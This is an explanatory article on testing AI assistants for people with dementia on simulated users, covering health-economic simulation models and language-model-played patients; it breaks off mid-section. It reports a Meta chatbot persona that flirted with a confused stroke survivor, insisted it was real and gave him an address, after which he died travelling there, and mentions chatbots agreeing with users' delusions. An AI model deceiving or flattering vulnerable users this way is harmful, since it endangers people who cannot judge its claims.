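# Testing AI assistants on simulated people with cognitive impairment

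## Cognitive impairment, AI assistants and the reasons to test on simulated people first

Developers can test an AI assistant on simulated people before any real person uses it. A simulated person is a computer model that takes the place of the user. A model of someone with cognitive impairment (a lasting loss of memory, attention, reasoning or orientation) may skip a step, misread a prompt or get lost. These errors occur partly at random, so two runs of the same test can turn out differently. In this field, "assistant" means any AI system that prompts, guides or answers a user, or keeps them company, from a chatbot to a smartwatch that gives directions.

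The idea of testing on simulated people comes from health technology assessment (HTA), the systematic evaluation of the benefits, harms and costs of a treatment, device or service, usually to inform a decision about whether to adopt it. Trials seldom provide all the evidence such a decision needs. They may follow patients for two years when the treatment lasts for life, and analysts have long used simulated patients to estimate the rest. By 2023, researchers had also begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to play the patient. Simulation is attractive for testing assistants meant for people with cognitive impairment because a first trial on real people is hard to run and may upset them, while releasing an untested product may do more harm.

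### Cognitive impairment and its grades

Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in memory or thinking that goes beyond normal ageing but leaves people able to live independently, perhaps with more effort than before. People with dementia gradually lose that independence. Over 55 million people now live with dementia, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, a summary of an article by the business scholar Julian De Freitas. *The Use of Assistive Technology*, a report from ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, describes how shopping, paying bills and managing medication become difficult, and how people may later need help with bathing, dressing and eating.

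Each kind of impairment matters to an assistant in a different way. *Affect Control Processes* (2013), a paper on emotionally aware prompting, notes that people with failing short-term memory can forget the next step of a task or what an important object looks like. Poor attention can make people lose track of a task halfway through. In *The Use of an Intelligent Prompting System for People with Dementia*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues describe a woman who would drift from washing her hands to wiping the sink with the towel. Someone who has lost their orientation may not find the dining room of their own nursing home. Weakened reasoning is harder to see and probably matters most with chatbots, because errors in a fluent answer are hard to spot.

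Clinicians commonly grade severity with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of orientation, recall, attention and language with a maximum of 30 points. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, treated scores of 26 to 30 as no impairment, 20 to 25 as mild, 10 to 19 as moderate and 9 or less as severe. The Clinical Dementia Rating is instead based on a clinician's interviews with the person and someone who knows them well. The clinician rates memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. The overall rating runs from 0 (no dementia) through 0.5 (very mild or questionable) to 3 (severe).

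These grades are less precise than they look. In their case study of the woman with the towel, published a year before the COACH trial, Mihailidis and colleagues set the cutoff for severe impairment at 12 points. By that cutoff, four of the five people whom the trial classed as moderate would have been severe at the start. One participant's score rose from 12 to 18 between the start and end of the trial. The man with the highest score in the group washed his hands less independently than the others with moderate dementia, so the researchers concluded that the MMSE alone does not indicate who will do well with such a device. Anyone who builds a simulated user from a severity score alone will have the same problem.

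### The assistants

Prompting devices have the longest history. COACH, the subject of the 2008 trial, uses a ceiling camera to estimate which of five handwashing steps a person has reached. If the person gets stuck, it plays a brief recorded prompt, then a more explicit one or one with a video, and calls the caregiver if nothing works. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* cites a review that found 30 published studies of prompting systems. Some of these systems use sensors throughout the home and need no input, while others are phone or tablet apps in which the user presses a button to get the next step.

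Wayfinding devices give similar help to people as they move around. *AI-assisted ethics* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart bracelet for nursing-home residents that detects disorientation, gives directional cues and alerts a caregiver if the cues fail.

Conversational assistants are newer and less predictable. *AI-Care* (2026) describes a voice assistant that handles care-coordination tasks for older adults with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, and sets no strict time limit on their replies. People with cognitive impairment also use general medical chatbots. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of 45 people with cognitive impairment had used a medical question-answering assistant, and 12 had used a chatbot for companionship.

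The case for companion chatbots is serious. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, De Freitas points out that they do not tire of the same question or story, and that a week of brief exchanges has eased loneliness, most of all among people who were most isolated at the start. The chatbots can also remind users to eat or take medication.

For a tester, the main difference between devices is whether they have a fixed set of outputs. All of COACH's prompts fit on a single page, so a clinician can read every one before anyone uses the device. Nobody can check a chatbot this way, because each reply depends on what the user has just typed.

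### What can go wrong

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of injury, from a harm, which is the injury itself. A wrong answer about a dose is a hazard. Whether it leads to harm depends on whether the user ignores it, checks it with a daughter or acts on it, and cognitive impairment changes how likely each of these responses is.

The most obvious hazard is wrong advice, which also affects people without cognitive impairment. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit over advice to a man about his mental health struggles, though its claims are so far only allegations. Language models also tend to agree with their users, and De Freitas warns that this could reinforce the delusions and hallucinations that some people with dementia have. He also warns that a companion that seems to help may, over time,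 displace human visitors, whose company is known to delay dementia's onset and progression. Devices can also take away autonomy directly. Schicktanz and colleagues mention systems that might lock doors according to a resident's apparent mental state.

It is unclear how often any of this happens. In *Cognitive impairment and assistive devices*, Alkadri and Jutai started with 510 articles published up to 2015 and kept 15 on the benefits and risks of devices for older people with cognitive impairment. Several of the 15 were about walking aids and wheelchairs. They concluded that people with cognitive impairment were more likely than others to use devices ineffectively, and that the evidence on safety was weak.

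In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former cook in New Jersey. His death is unusually well documented because his family gave reporters the chatbot transcript. He had never regained his concentration after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away, so he had no diagnosis.

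Wongbandue came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created, on Facebook Messenger. His first message was the single letter T, and the whole conversation ran to only about a thousand words. A notice at the top said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Wongbandue wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot flirted and proposed a meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it said it was and gave him a street address in New York with a door code. On 25 March he packed a suitcase. His wife hid his phone, his daughter pleaded with him, and the police said they could not stop him from leaving. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on the death.

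The fall was an accident that could have happened on another errand, but the chatbot gave him the false belief that sent him out that evening. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), a machine-generated entry in an incident database that does not carry the organisation's official view, goes further and treats the death as a direct consequence of the system's outputs. His daughter thought that he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Nobody can check that in his case, but a tester can rerun the conversation with a simulated person and change that one reply. The result will depend on how accurately the simulation models the way a man in his condition forms beliefs.

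Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter chatted with the same persona and others like it. The personas still flirted, often suggested meeting in person, and assured the reporter that they were real. Such chats can show that the hazard persists, but not how many confused users would set out to meet a chatbot. A healthy tester is also unlikely to open with a stray letter or mention a stroke, as a confused user might.

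### Why early trials are difficult

Consent is the first obstacle to trying the product on a few impaired volunteers, even under supervision. People with moderate or severe dementia often cannot weigh up a study and agree to it, so the decision may fall to a surrogate, who will not experience what the device is like to use. In the COACH trial, substitute decision makers signed on participants' behalf. König, Francis and colleagues, in *Qualitative study of affective identities in dementia patients*, also used surrogates, often relatives, for any care-home resident who could not consent.

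Such trials are also slow and expensive for the evidence they produce. For COACH, Mihailidis and colleagues refitted a washroom in a Toronto care facility and hired a caregiver. They recruited eight people but lost two, one to unrelated illness and one because her aggressive behaviour worried the team. The other six each had 40 handwashing sessions over eight weeks. With the device on, the five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without a caregiver's help, up from 4.4, and caregiver interactions fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per session. The sixth, who had severe dementia, needed the caregiver as much as before. The researchers said the sample was too small to draw conclusions about wider use. More recently, only a few users tried *AI-Care*, and all were women.

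Participants may be unable to report what is wrong. Schicktanz and colleagues argue that people with dementia cannot give designers detailed comments, which is too strong as a general statement. Several COACH users answered the recorded voice quite coherently, and one regularly declined the soap with a polite "No thank you". But these replies did not explain why people ignored most of the prompts, so the team had to work that out from video.

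Testing an assistant can also distress the people who use it. Schicktanz and colleagues, citing the 2008 trial of COACH, state that it "served only to prompt fear and anger in some cases". The trial report by Mihailidis and colleagues does not mention fear. It describes irritation, confusion and frustration, mostly after mistaken prompts, and one woman who would tell the device to "Shut up", but says that the errors did not seem to cause "significant upset". König and colleagues, looking back on COACH, describe confusion or agitation in some users. The evidence therefore supports moderate distress, which is still a reason for care with people who did not themselves agree to take part.

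COACH gave 152 mistaken prompts, which came in 26% of the cases where the person was doing the step correctly. Of the 152, 107 told people to use the soap, and 59 of those came after they had finished all five steps, mostly while they were drying their hands. The designers had let the software's estimate drift slowly from "finished" back to "hands not washed" so that it could recover if it had wrongly marked the task as finished. When people dried their hands slowly, the estimate had time to drift back, and the voice told them to start again.

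### Tests in real settings, in laboratories and by computer

Schicktanz and colleagues distinguish three places to run a test. *In situ* is the real setting, such as a ward or a home, *in vitro* is a laboratory that mimics one, and *in silico* is a computer simulation of the users, the device and their surroundings. These categories can overlap. For example, the COACH trial used real residents in their own care facility, but in a washroom set aside for the study, and staff brought every participant to the sink in a wheelchair to avoid falls.

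Laboratory tests can also be run without impaired people. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (2012) reports a test in which a handwashing model that had already run in simulation guided a real person impersonating an older adult with mild-to-moderate dementia. The system tracked the person's hands and prompted for the soap, the tap and the rinse in turn. This is a sensible check on cameras and software, but it cannot show whether a confused person would find the system's voice alarming, because the person doing the impersonation knows what the voice is.

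Simulation lets a tester vary the user as well as the device. In *Affect Control Processes*, three numbers define the simulated person's identity by how good, how powerful and how active people feel such a person to be. The identity "patient" scores 0.90, −0.69 and −1.05, which means mildly good but rather powerless and passive. In preliminary runs, a fixed emotional style of prompting worked well for some identities and badly for others, while a style that adapted to the user worked across them. A trial with six residents could hardly have separated those effects. But the result depends on the theory of emotion behind the model, and real residents may not behave as that theory predicts.

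The main reason Schicktanz and colleagues give for starting with simulated people is that repeated runs cost little and expose nobody to a prototype. A simulated user who took a long time with the towel would have triggered the same false soap prompts before any resident heard them, but only if someone on the team had thought to make the simulated user slow.

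## Simulation models in health technology assessment and how chance enters them

A simulated person may take too long with the towel because that person is always slow, or because one wash in fifty takes longer by chance. The most common models in health technology assessment can't represent either case because they don't include individual people. *Systematic narrative review of decision frameworks to select the appropriate modelling approaches* reports that analysts still rely mainly on decision trees, which map the possible results of a choice, and Markov cohort models, which follow a whole group through time. It also reports that different types of model can lead to conflicting policy recommendations. When the product is an assistant, the type of model also limits which harms can appear in the results.

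### Cohort models

A cohort model divides a population among a fixed set of states and calculates the share in each state after every time step, or cycle. Suppose each resident of a nursing home is either oriented or disoriented. In any given minute, an oriented resident has a 0.05 chance of becoming disoriented, and a disoriented resident has a 0.10 chance of recovering without help. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) If everyone starts out oriented, 5% are disoriented after one minute. After two minutes the share is 9.25%, made up of 4.75% who have just become disoriented and 4.5% who have not yet recovered. It reaches 32% after twenty minutes and levels off at a third, where recoveries and new episodes balance.

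*An Introductory Tutorial on Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (Alarid-Escudero, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2020) gives this calculation for any number of states as m(t+1) = m(t)P, where m(t) is the list of shares at time t and P is a table of the chances of moving from each state to every other state or staying put. Each row of P must add up to 1. The calculation uses probabilities but no random draws, so it gives the same answer every time.

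It also rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that everyone in a state is identical. The second, the Markov assumption that gives these models their name, is that the chance of leaving a state depends only on the current state, not on how long a person has been there or what happened earlier. A resident who has wandered for an hour is therefore as likely to recover in the next minute as one who has just taken a wrong turn.

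Published probabilities often cover a year, while a model may need shorter cycles. A person who avoids an event for a whole year must avoid it in twelve months running, so (1 − p_month)^12 = 1 − p_year, and the monthly probability is

p_month = 1 − (1 − p_year)^(1/12)

In an illustrative example from a Dutch model of dementia care, people with mild dementia have a 0.37 chance of moving from home care to a nursing home within a year. The formula converts this to 3.8% a month. Dividing by twelve would give 3.1%, and at that rate only 31% of people would move within a year instead of 37%. As Alarid-Escudero and colleagues note, the conversion assumes a constant risk throughout the year. It is exact only when people can leave the state in just one way, and people with mild dementia can also get worse or die. An analyst could use the same arithmetic to turn a yearly risk of falling into a risk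 per minute, but the result would be of little use because people do not fall at a steady rate through the day and night.

In *Assessing technologies in dementia care*, Fu, Handels and colleagues (2026) present the Dutch model, which they designed for AI products. They had three in mind: a talking assistant that guides people through cooking, a musical robot, and a system that searches nursing-home records for signs that a resident's behaviour or quality of life will soon worsen. The model has ten states: death, and nine combinations of severity (mild, moderate or severe dementia) with care (no formal care, home care or a nursing home). Each living state has an average quality of life for the person and their carers, and an average cost of care. A technology can improve those averages or lower the chance of moving to more intensive care.

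Early trials of such products will probably last only 2 to 12 weeks, while the model simulates the rest of people's lives. Fu and colleagues propose to estimate long-term effects from surrogate outcomes, which are short-term measures that stand in for long-term ones. If a pilot found that carers felt less burdened, for example, the analyst would look up how strongly burden predicts nursing-home admission and lower the model's admission risk to match. This assumes the link is causal, which the researchers acknowledge is uncertain. The paper describes the design but does not yet report results.

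Fu and colleagues considered simulating individuals, since AI products adapt to each user. Their cooking assistant, for example, might remind one person of the next step and switch off the stove for another. They chose a cohort model because they wanted the average effect on the target population, could model subgroups separately, and had too little data to simulate individuals. This is a reasonable choice for a funding decision.

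The model leaves out a great deal about safety. It has no state for a burn or for being lost, and the chance of death depends only on severity and type of care. If the cooking assistant left the gas on for one user in a thousand, the results would change only if someone had already included those accidents in the averages. This model is not unusual. Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*, point out that economic evaluations do not always quantify harms, although the same models could. An analyst can count harmful events along with benefits, and divide the extra harms of a new technology by its extra benefits.

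Adding a state for the harm solves only part of the problem. In the nursing home, a third of residents are disoriented at any moment. That could mean that every resident is disoriented for ten minutes in every half hour, or that the same third are disoriented all day, which is much more dangerous.

### Models that follow individuals

Microsimulation can use the same states and probabilities as a cohort model, but it follows one person at a time. For each minute that a resident is disoriented, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the resident recovers if the number is below 0.10. Over many residents and many minutes, the share who are disoriented settles near a third, as in the cohort model. Unlike the cohort model, microsimulation also records how long each resident was disoriented, such as two minutes for one and half an hour for another.

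A model that follows individuals can also drop the Markov assumption. *Choosing an epidemiological model structure for the economic evaluation of non-communicable disease* explains that an individual-level model can record how long each person has been in a state and change their probabilities accordingly, which a cohort model cannot fully do. *Simulation modeling to assess performance of integrated healthcare systems* describes "tracking variables" that store a person's past. For instance, a resident who has ignored two prompts could become less likely to follow a third. A basic microsimulation does not model interactions between people. If the program runs each resident separately, every call for help gets an immediate answer because no other resident is calling.

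Discrete-event simulation can add the missing queue. The program draws the time of the next event, such as a recovery after 13 minutes, and jumps to it instead of advancing in fixed cycles. Karnon, Stahl and colleagues (2012) write in *Modeling using discrete event simulation* that most early uses in health care dealt with services short of resources, and that analysts later applied the method to specific technologies. Both uses matter for an assistant that calls staff. If three watches raise an alarm at 3 a.m. and only one nurse is on duty, the third resident has to wait, and the wait may do more harm than the disorientation. A test of one user with one watch would not reveal this delay.

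Some harms spread between people even when nobody is waiting in a queue. A nurse who has answered ten false alarms may walk more slowly to the eleventh, and a confused resident may follow another out of the door. Agent-based models handle such cases most naturally because each simulated person follows rules for responding to their surroundings and to other people. SimDem, the nursing-home simulation by Schicktanz and colleagues, is an agent-based model. An agent's rules can also make it forget its objective, so *Simulation modeling to assess performance of integrated healthcare systems* is too narrow for dementia when it describes agents as responding rationally in pursuit of an objective.

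The weakness of agent-based models is the evidence behind their rules. The modeller has to decide, for example, how many false alarms it takes before the nurse slows down. If this number is a guess, the results will look more precise than they are. And if an agent has no rule for fright, repeated runs of the simulation will never show it being frightened by a voice from the ceiling.

In practice these labels are used loosely. *Hybrid simulation modelling for dementia care services planning* (Evenden, Brailsford and colleagues, 2020) combined two methods to estimate future care needs in the south of England. At the population level it used system dynamics, which treats people as a quantity flowing between groups. Healthy people in each five-year age group flow towards dementia or death. Whenever the flow into dementia adds up to another whole person, the program creates an individual agent.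 Each agent has its own score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, which the program updates every month, and its own rate of decline, which varies around a slow, intermediate or fast pattern.

Simulating individuals shows differences that an average would hide. Agents lived with dementia for about 7.7 years on average, but those who declined slowly lived with it for 9.2 years and those who declined fast for 3.4. Care for the fast group cost £45,100 a year, against £25,400 for the slow group. Medication held back decline for twelve months in 30% of agents and had no effect on the rest, so it reduced the average lifetime cost of care by only £3,100, from £220,800. A healthier lifestyle, which also helped 30%, reduced it by £15,200.

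Yet these agents do not meet or influence each other, and Evenden and colleagues leave social contact for later versions. The agents are linked only through deaths. The population level fixes the number of deaths in each age group, so if the program picks an agent whose death a healthier lifestyle has postponed, it removes a different one. Apart from that, the individual half of the model is closer to a microsimulation. Its monthly steps suit planning for nursing-home places, but an agent's score on a memory test can fall by ten points without the model simulating any everyday lapse, such as leaving a tap running.

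### Behaviour models built from rules and probabilities

Francillette, Boucher and colleagues (2020) wanted to test smart homes that detect a resident's mistakes, without first having to recruit people with cognitive impairment and fit out an apartment. In *Modeling the behavior of persons with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's*, they describe a stochastic behaviour model, a set of rules that gives the probability of each next action, which they used to control a figure in a virtual apartment.

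The rules take the form of a behaviour tree. *The Virtual Environment for Rapid Prototyping of the Intelligent Environment*, a paper on an earlier smart-home simulator, explains that video-game programmers often use such trees to direct characters that no player controls. The tips of the tree are single actions, such as picking up a cup. The branching points determine how the actions combine. One type of branching point requires all its actions to be done in order, another tries alternatives until one works (tea if there is no coffee), and a third goes through its actions in random order.

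Francillette and colleagues added two types of error node to this error-free plan. An omission node skips an action with a set probability but marks it as successful for the rest of the tree. In the laundry task, the figure may start the machine without fetching the detergent. A substitution node swaps in a different action, so the figure may load the dishwasher instead of the washing machine. Because a skipped action counts as done, one error can cause another several steps later. If the figure forgets to put the pasta in the water, it gets stuck when it has to drain the pasta.

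Memory loss is simulated separately. The figure has a mental map of the rooms, the furniture and the small objects kept in or on the furniture. At intervals set by the tester, the program may delete or falsify an entry in this map. The figure then has to search the apartment, and while searching it may forget what it was looking for or why. When it gets stuck, it can go back a few steps and try again, or wave for help.

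Three specialists in cognitive disorders watched twelve videos of the figure cooking a meal, setting the table and clearing up, and labelled the figure in each as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. All three gave the intended label for five of the videos, and at least two did so for ten. The person who made the videos was not a specialist, set the error probabilities arbitrarily, and discarded runs that did not look right for the intended label. The specialists therefore saw only runs that already matched a layperson's idea of the condition, which makes their agreement less impressive. One specialist gave the figure's slowness as the reason for a diagnosis, although the figure had made no mistakes. The experiment shows that the model can produce recognisable behaviour, but it did not measure how often real people with mild cognitive impairment make particular mistakes,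 such as forgetting the detergent.

In the second experiment, a simulated person with mild impairment had a 20% chance of error at each error node. The 100 runs averaged seven errors, but some had none and one had fourteen. Francillette and colleagues thought this spread too wide for mild impairment and would have kept only 21 of the runs. Their alternative sets a quota of two to four errors for the whole task, and the program adjusts the probabilities during the run to meet it. This reduced the average to four errors.

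The quota is sensible for generating sensor data that fit a label, but a safety test needs the number of errors to vary. No real person makes a fixed number of mistakes a day, and the run with fourteen errors may be the one in which the stove stays on. If such runs are too frequent, correcting the probabilities against observations of real people is better than excluding the runs.

The figure also never misunderstands help or gets annoyed by it. When it waves for help, the program gives it the rest of the plan and it carries on. Anyone testing an assistant would have to add misunderstanding and annoyance, each with its own probability. Liappas, Teriús-Padrón and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing Smart Home Awareness*, instead model daily activities in Alzheimer's disease with a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of how people perceive, remember and decide. In principle, a lapse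 can then result from a weakened memory process rather than from a number the tester typed in, though the tester still has to decide how weak to make the memory.

### Chance, lasting differences and uncertainty

All these models need a source of variation, but random draws should not supply all of it. *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein, Fenwick and colleagues, 2012), guidance from a task force of two professional societies for health modelling, distinguishes four concepts that are easy to confuse. Stochastic uncertainty is pure chance, as when the same resident is lost for three minutes on Monday and twelve on Tuesday without having changed in any way. Heterogeneity means lasting differences between people, such as one resident usually recovering sooner than another. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing a number's true value, such as whether the chance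 of recovery is 0.10 or 0.08. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model itself, for example whether any constant chance per minute can describe how people find their way again.

Healthcare Economist's *Types of uncertainty in health economic modelling* (2025) defines heterogeneity as variation that people's characteristics can explain, and stochastic uncertainty, or chance, as variation that they cannot. YHEC's *Stochastic modelling* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy in York, also ties heterogeneity to observed characteristics. Under these definitions, a lasting difference between people counts as chance if nobody has measured it. Treating it as chance is usually harmless when the analyst wants an average cost, but in tests of an assistant it can hide most of the danger, as a small extension of the nursing-home example shows.

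Suppose every resident now wears a watch that detects disorientation and gives directions. In each minute of an episode, the watch adds an independent 0.20 chance of recovery. A resident stays lost only if unaided recovery and the watch both fail, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the chance of recovery in any minute is 0.28. If r is that chance, the average episode lasts 1/r minutes, residents spend a fraction 0.05/(0.05 + r) of their time disoriented, and a fraction (1 − r)^20 of episodes last more than twenty minutes.

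| Residents | Chance of recovery per minute | Average episode | Time disoriented | Episodes over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watch | 0.10 | 10 minutes | 33% | 12% |
| Watch adds 0.20 for everyone | 0.28 | 3.6 minutes | 15% | 0.14% |
| Watch adds 0.40 | 0.46 | 2.2 minutes | 10% | under 0.001% |
| Watch adds nothing | 0.10 | 10 minutes | 33% | 12% |

If everyone responds to the watch in the same way, time spent disoriented falls by more than half, and long episodes, in which a resident might reach a road or spend a winter night outdoors, almost disappear.

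Suppose instead that half the residents respond well, with an added chance of 0.40, and the other half never respond, perhaps because they cannot hear the watch or do not connect the voice with themselves. The average added chance is still 0.20, and the average chance of recovery in the first minute of an episode is still 0.28, halfway between 0.46 for those who respond and 0.10 for those who don't. But if both halves have equal numbers of episodes, about 6% of all episodes now last more than twenty minutes, roughly 43 times as many as when everyone responds alike. Nearly all of these long episodes happen to residents whom the watch does not help. (Over a fixed period the figure is closer to 5%, because people who recover quickly have time for more episodes.) Time spent disoriented also rises, from 15% to about 22%, so a model that gives everyone the average response underestimates even the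 average time spent disoriented.

The reason is that the program makes its random draws for chance and for heterogeneity at different times. A resident with a 0.20 chance of heeding the watch gets a new draw every minute, so twenty failures in a row are very unlikely. A resident who cannot hear the watch has had one bad draw that applies to every minute of every episode. The program should therefore draw lasting traits once per person and keep them, as Evenden and colleagues do with their agents' response to medication. A cohort model with a single average response cannot do this, but an analyst who already knew about the two groups could run them separately, as Fu and colleagues suggest for subgroups.

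Uncertainty about a parameter's true value needs another kind of random draw. Suppose that everyone responds alike, but a small pilot study could only place the watch's added chance between 0.15 and 0.25. At the lower end, 0.47% of episodes exceed twenty minutes, and at the upper end 0.04% do, a twelvefold difference. Analysts usually handle this with probabilistic sensitivity analysis, in which they draw a new set of parameters for each run of the model and look at the spread of results. In their tutorial example, Alarid-Escudero and colleagues draw 1,000 sets. One parameter, the yearly chance of falling ill, averages 0.15 and varies about as much as an estimate from 30 cases among 200 people would. Parameters drawn this way have to stay the same for everyone within a run. If the program drew new values for each resident, the errors would largely cancel out, and the result would look far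 more certain than it is.

Evenden and colleagues varied three inputs, two death rates and the rate of new cases, by up to 20% in either direction. Using eleven values for each input gave 1,331 runs and almost 2.8 million agents. They report an average time with dementia of 7.671 years, plus or minus 0.027. This margin describes only how precisely they know the average over all the runs, and more runs would shrink it. The range in which the true answer probably lies must be much wider.

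Random draws cannot test a model's structure, so the analyst has to build a second version to do that. Fu and colleagues had to choose a structure when they modelled technologies that help people carry out daily tasks. Some dementia models would treat better functioning as slower progression of the disease, and people would then keep the benefit after they stopped using the device. Fu and colleagues assumed that the benefit ends when use ends, so they let the device affect moves between types of care instead. A different structure would have produced a different estimate from the same pilot data.

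The watch example also includes a structural assumption that recovery is equally likely in every minute of an episode. Recovery may well get harder as a resident walks further from familiar places and grows more anxious. If the chance of recovery per minute is 0.28 for the first five minutes and 0.14 after that, the average episode lengthens only from 3.6 to 4.3 minutes, but the share of episodes longer than twenty minutes rises fourteenfold, to 2%.

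Records of how long episodes last may not show which version is right. Suppose the watch helps half the residents and not the others. Those it helps soon recover, and after five minutes about 93% of those still lost are people the watch does not help. The overall chance of recovery has by then fallen from 0.28 to about 0.13, although no individual's chance has changed. The pooled data closely resemble those from a population of similar people who all find recovery harder as time passes. If recovery does get harder for everyone, the watch should alert a nurse after five minutes. If some residents never respond, staff need to find out who they are and not rely on the watch for them. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to observe several episodes in each person and see whether the long ones keep happening to the same people.

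## Simulated users played by language models

The simulated people described so far can get lost, skip the detergent or wave for help, which is enough for testing a watch or a recorded voice. But they cannot write sentences, and a conversation with a chatbot depends on the exact words of both sides. Thongbue Wongbandue began by typing a single letter and later asked repeatedly whether "Big sis Billie" was real. A model that records only that a user is confused cannot reproduce such a conversation, and a prewritten script cannot respond to chatbot replies its author did not foresee.

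A large language model can play the user in a conversation with the chatbot under test. Developers have three main ways to make it sound impaired. Prompting gives the model written instructions about the person it should play. Fine-tuning trains it further on example dialogues, which changes the model permanently. Developers can also alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token (a word or part of a word).

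### Prompting

Prompting is the cheapest of these methods. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where a visitor plays the caregiver and helps a simulated person with Alzheimer's disease through a task such as brushing teeth or taking medicine. The visitor chooses the stage of the disease (early, middle or late), the task, the care setting and how long the person has lived there. The program puts these choices into a prompt for gpt-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, along with a description of the stage, the current and next steps of the task, and the most recent part of the conversation. The prompt also includes an instruction to reply in one to three sentences, with any gestures in parentheses.

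Fourteen people tried the simulator in 18 sessions and rated 112 of its replies for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating stayed between about 3.5 and 4. Gangaraju and colleagues call the raters dementia-care experts, which slightly overstates their expertise. Any willing adult could take part, and half of the raters reported no role in dementia care, although all but one had some formal training.

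The raters' written comments, which covered 20 replies, are more informative than the average. Nine replies handled the task implausibly, for example by planning several steps ahead during a meal. Five were too compliant, five too well phrased and five wrong for the chosen stage. Four did not fit the care setting, as when a resident of an assisted-living home seemed to keep her own medicines, which staff there normally store centrally. These four had the lowest ratings, with an average of 2.0. (Some replies had more than one fault.)

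Many of these faults make the simulated person more capable and cooperative than a real one. In a safety test, an overly compliant user would never ignore a good prompt or tell the device to shut up, as one woman told COACH, so the test would miss those failures. The same user would also follow bad advice that a suspicious person might reject, so the test would overstate the harm. Without data on how often real people comply, a tester cannot tell which error is larger.

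### Persona drift

A prompted user may also become less impaired as the conversation goes on. *DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this persona drift, a gradual return to the fluent, polite style of a generic assistant. It probably happens because developers train chat models extensively to give clear and helpful answers, and a few lines of instructions have to counteract that training in every reply. Drift is a serious problem for a safety test because a confused person may get into the most trouble in long conversations. If the simulated user becomes more lucid by the tenth message, the chatbot will appear to have handled the confusion well.

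The ratings that Gangaraju and colleagues collected did not fall steadily as sessions went on. But half the sessions had ended by about the sixth turn, and visitors may have been quicker to leave conversations that were going badly. The data are therefore weak evidence about drift over long conversations.

### A statistical model that controls the words

Tracking the simulated person's condition outside the language model can limit drift. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train a robot that helps people with mild or moderate dementia to shop. At each step, a Markov model determines whether the simulated person is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, which gives 16 possible combinations. The program passes the result as four ones and zeros to GPT-4o, which writes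 what the person says and does. Because the prompt restates the person's condition at every step, the person cannot recover just because the language model has slipped back into its usual style.

Without help, a person in none of the four states has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful at the next step, 30% of becoming confused, 5% of becoming angry and 20% of becoming disengaged. Each state also makes the others more likely. Disengagement, for example, adds 20 percentage points to the chance of anger. Without help, forgetfulness, confusion and disengagement each have a 99% chance of continuing to the next step, and anger has a 100% chance.

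Yuan and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, guided by qualitative observations from earlier studies. If the program draws the four states separately, only 37% of unaided simulated people get through the first step without any of them, and 5% get through three steps. Shopping is harder than washing hands, but these rates still look low compared with the COACH trial, in which people with moderate dementia managed most handwashing steps alone even with the device off.

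The robot can do nothing, encourage the person, ask a guiding question or give a direct instruction. Encouragement cuts the chance that anger continues from 100% to 5%. A direct instruction does the same for forgetfulness and confusion, and also prevents either from starting at that step. The robot learned by trial and error which help to give in each state. It gained points when the person completed part of the task, and lost points for anger, delay and giving more help than necessary. It ended up averaging about 140 points, compared with about 70 for a robot that chose its help at random.

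Help never makes the person worse in this statistical model, so an instruction cannot confuse them and encouragement cannot irritate them. The probabilities depend only on the category of help, not on the robot's words. If the robot told someone to pick up the wrong tin, the model would still record an instruction and reduce the person's confusion. The simulation can therefore help to train a robot, but it cannot reveal the kind of failure that COACH's mistaken prompts caused. It also gives every simulated person the same probabilities, so their behaviour varies by chance but not because of lasting differences between them.

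Another weakness is that GPT-4o both writes the person's behaviour and interprets it for the robot, which may make confusion easier to recognise than it would be in a real person. Even so, the robot made mistakes, such as treating the simulated person's ordinary question about what to do next as a sign of forgetfulness.

### Fine-tuning on invented and recorded conversations

Song and colleagues used fine-tuning to make impairment a more stable part of the model. They wanted to cover nine kinds of dementia, including early Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia and several forms that mainly affect language. Recorded conversations are scarce and hard to share, so they had language models write the training dialogues.

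Their program starts each patient with a background and a type of dementia, adds a personality that fits them, and then adds long-term and recent memories. For each turn, it determines which memories the patient can still recall, plans the reply, writes the words and labels the accompanying gestures, facial expressions and sounds. A further step rejects implausible results, and dementia specialists checked the remaining dialogues. Song and colleagues used the resulting 2,709 dialogues to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuned model, DemMA, produces the plan, words and gestures in a single step.

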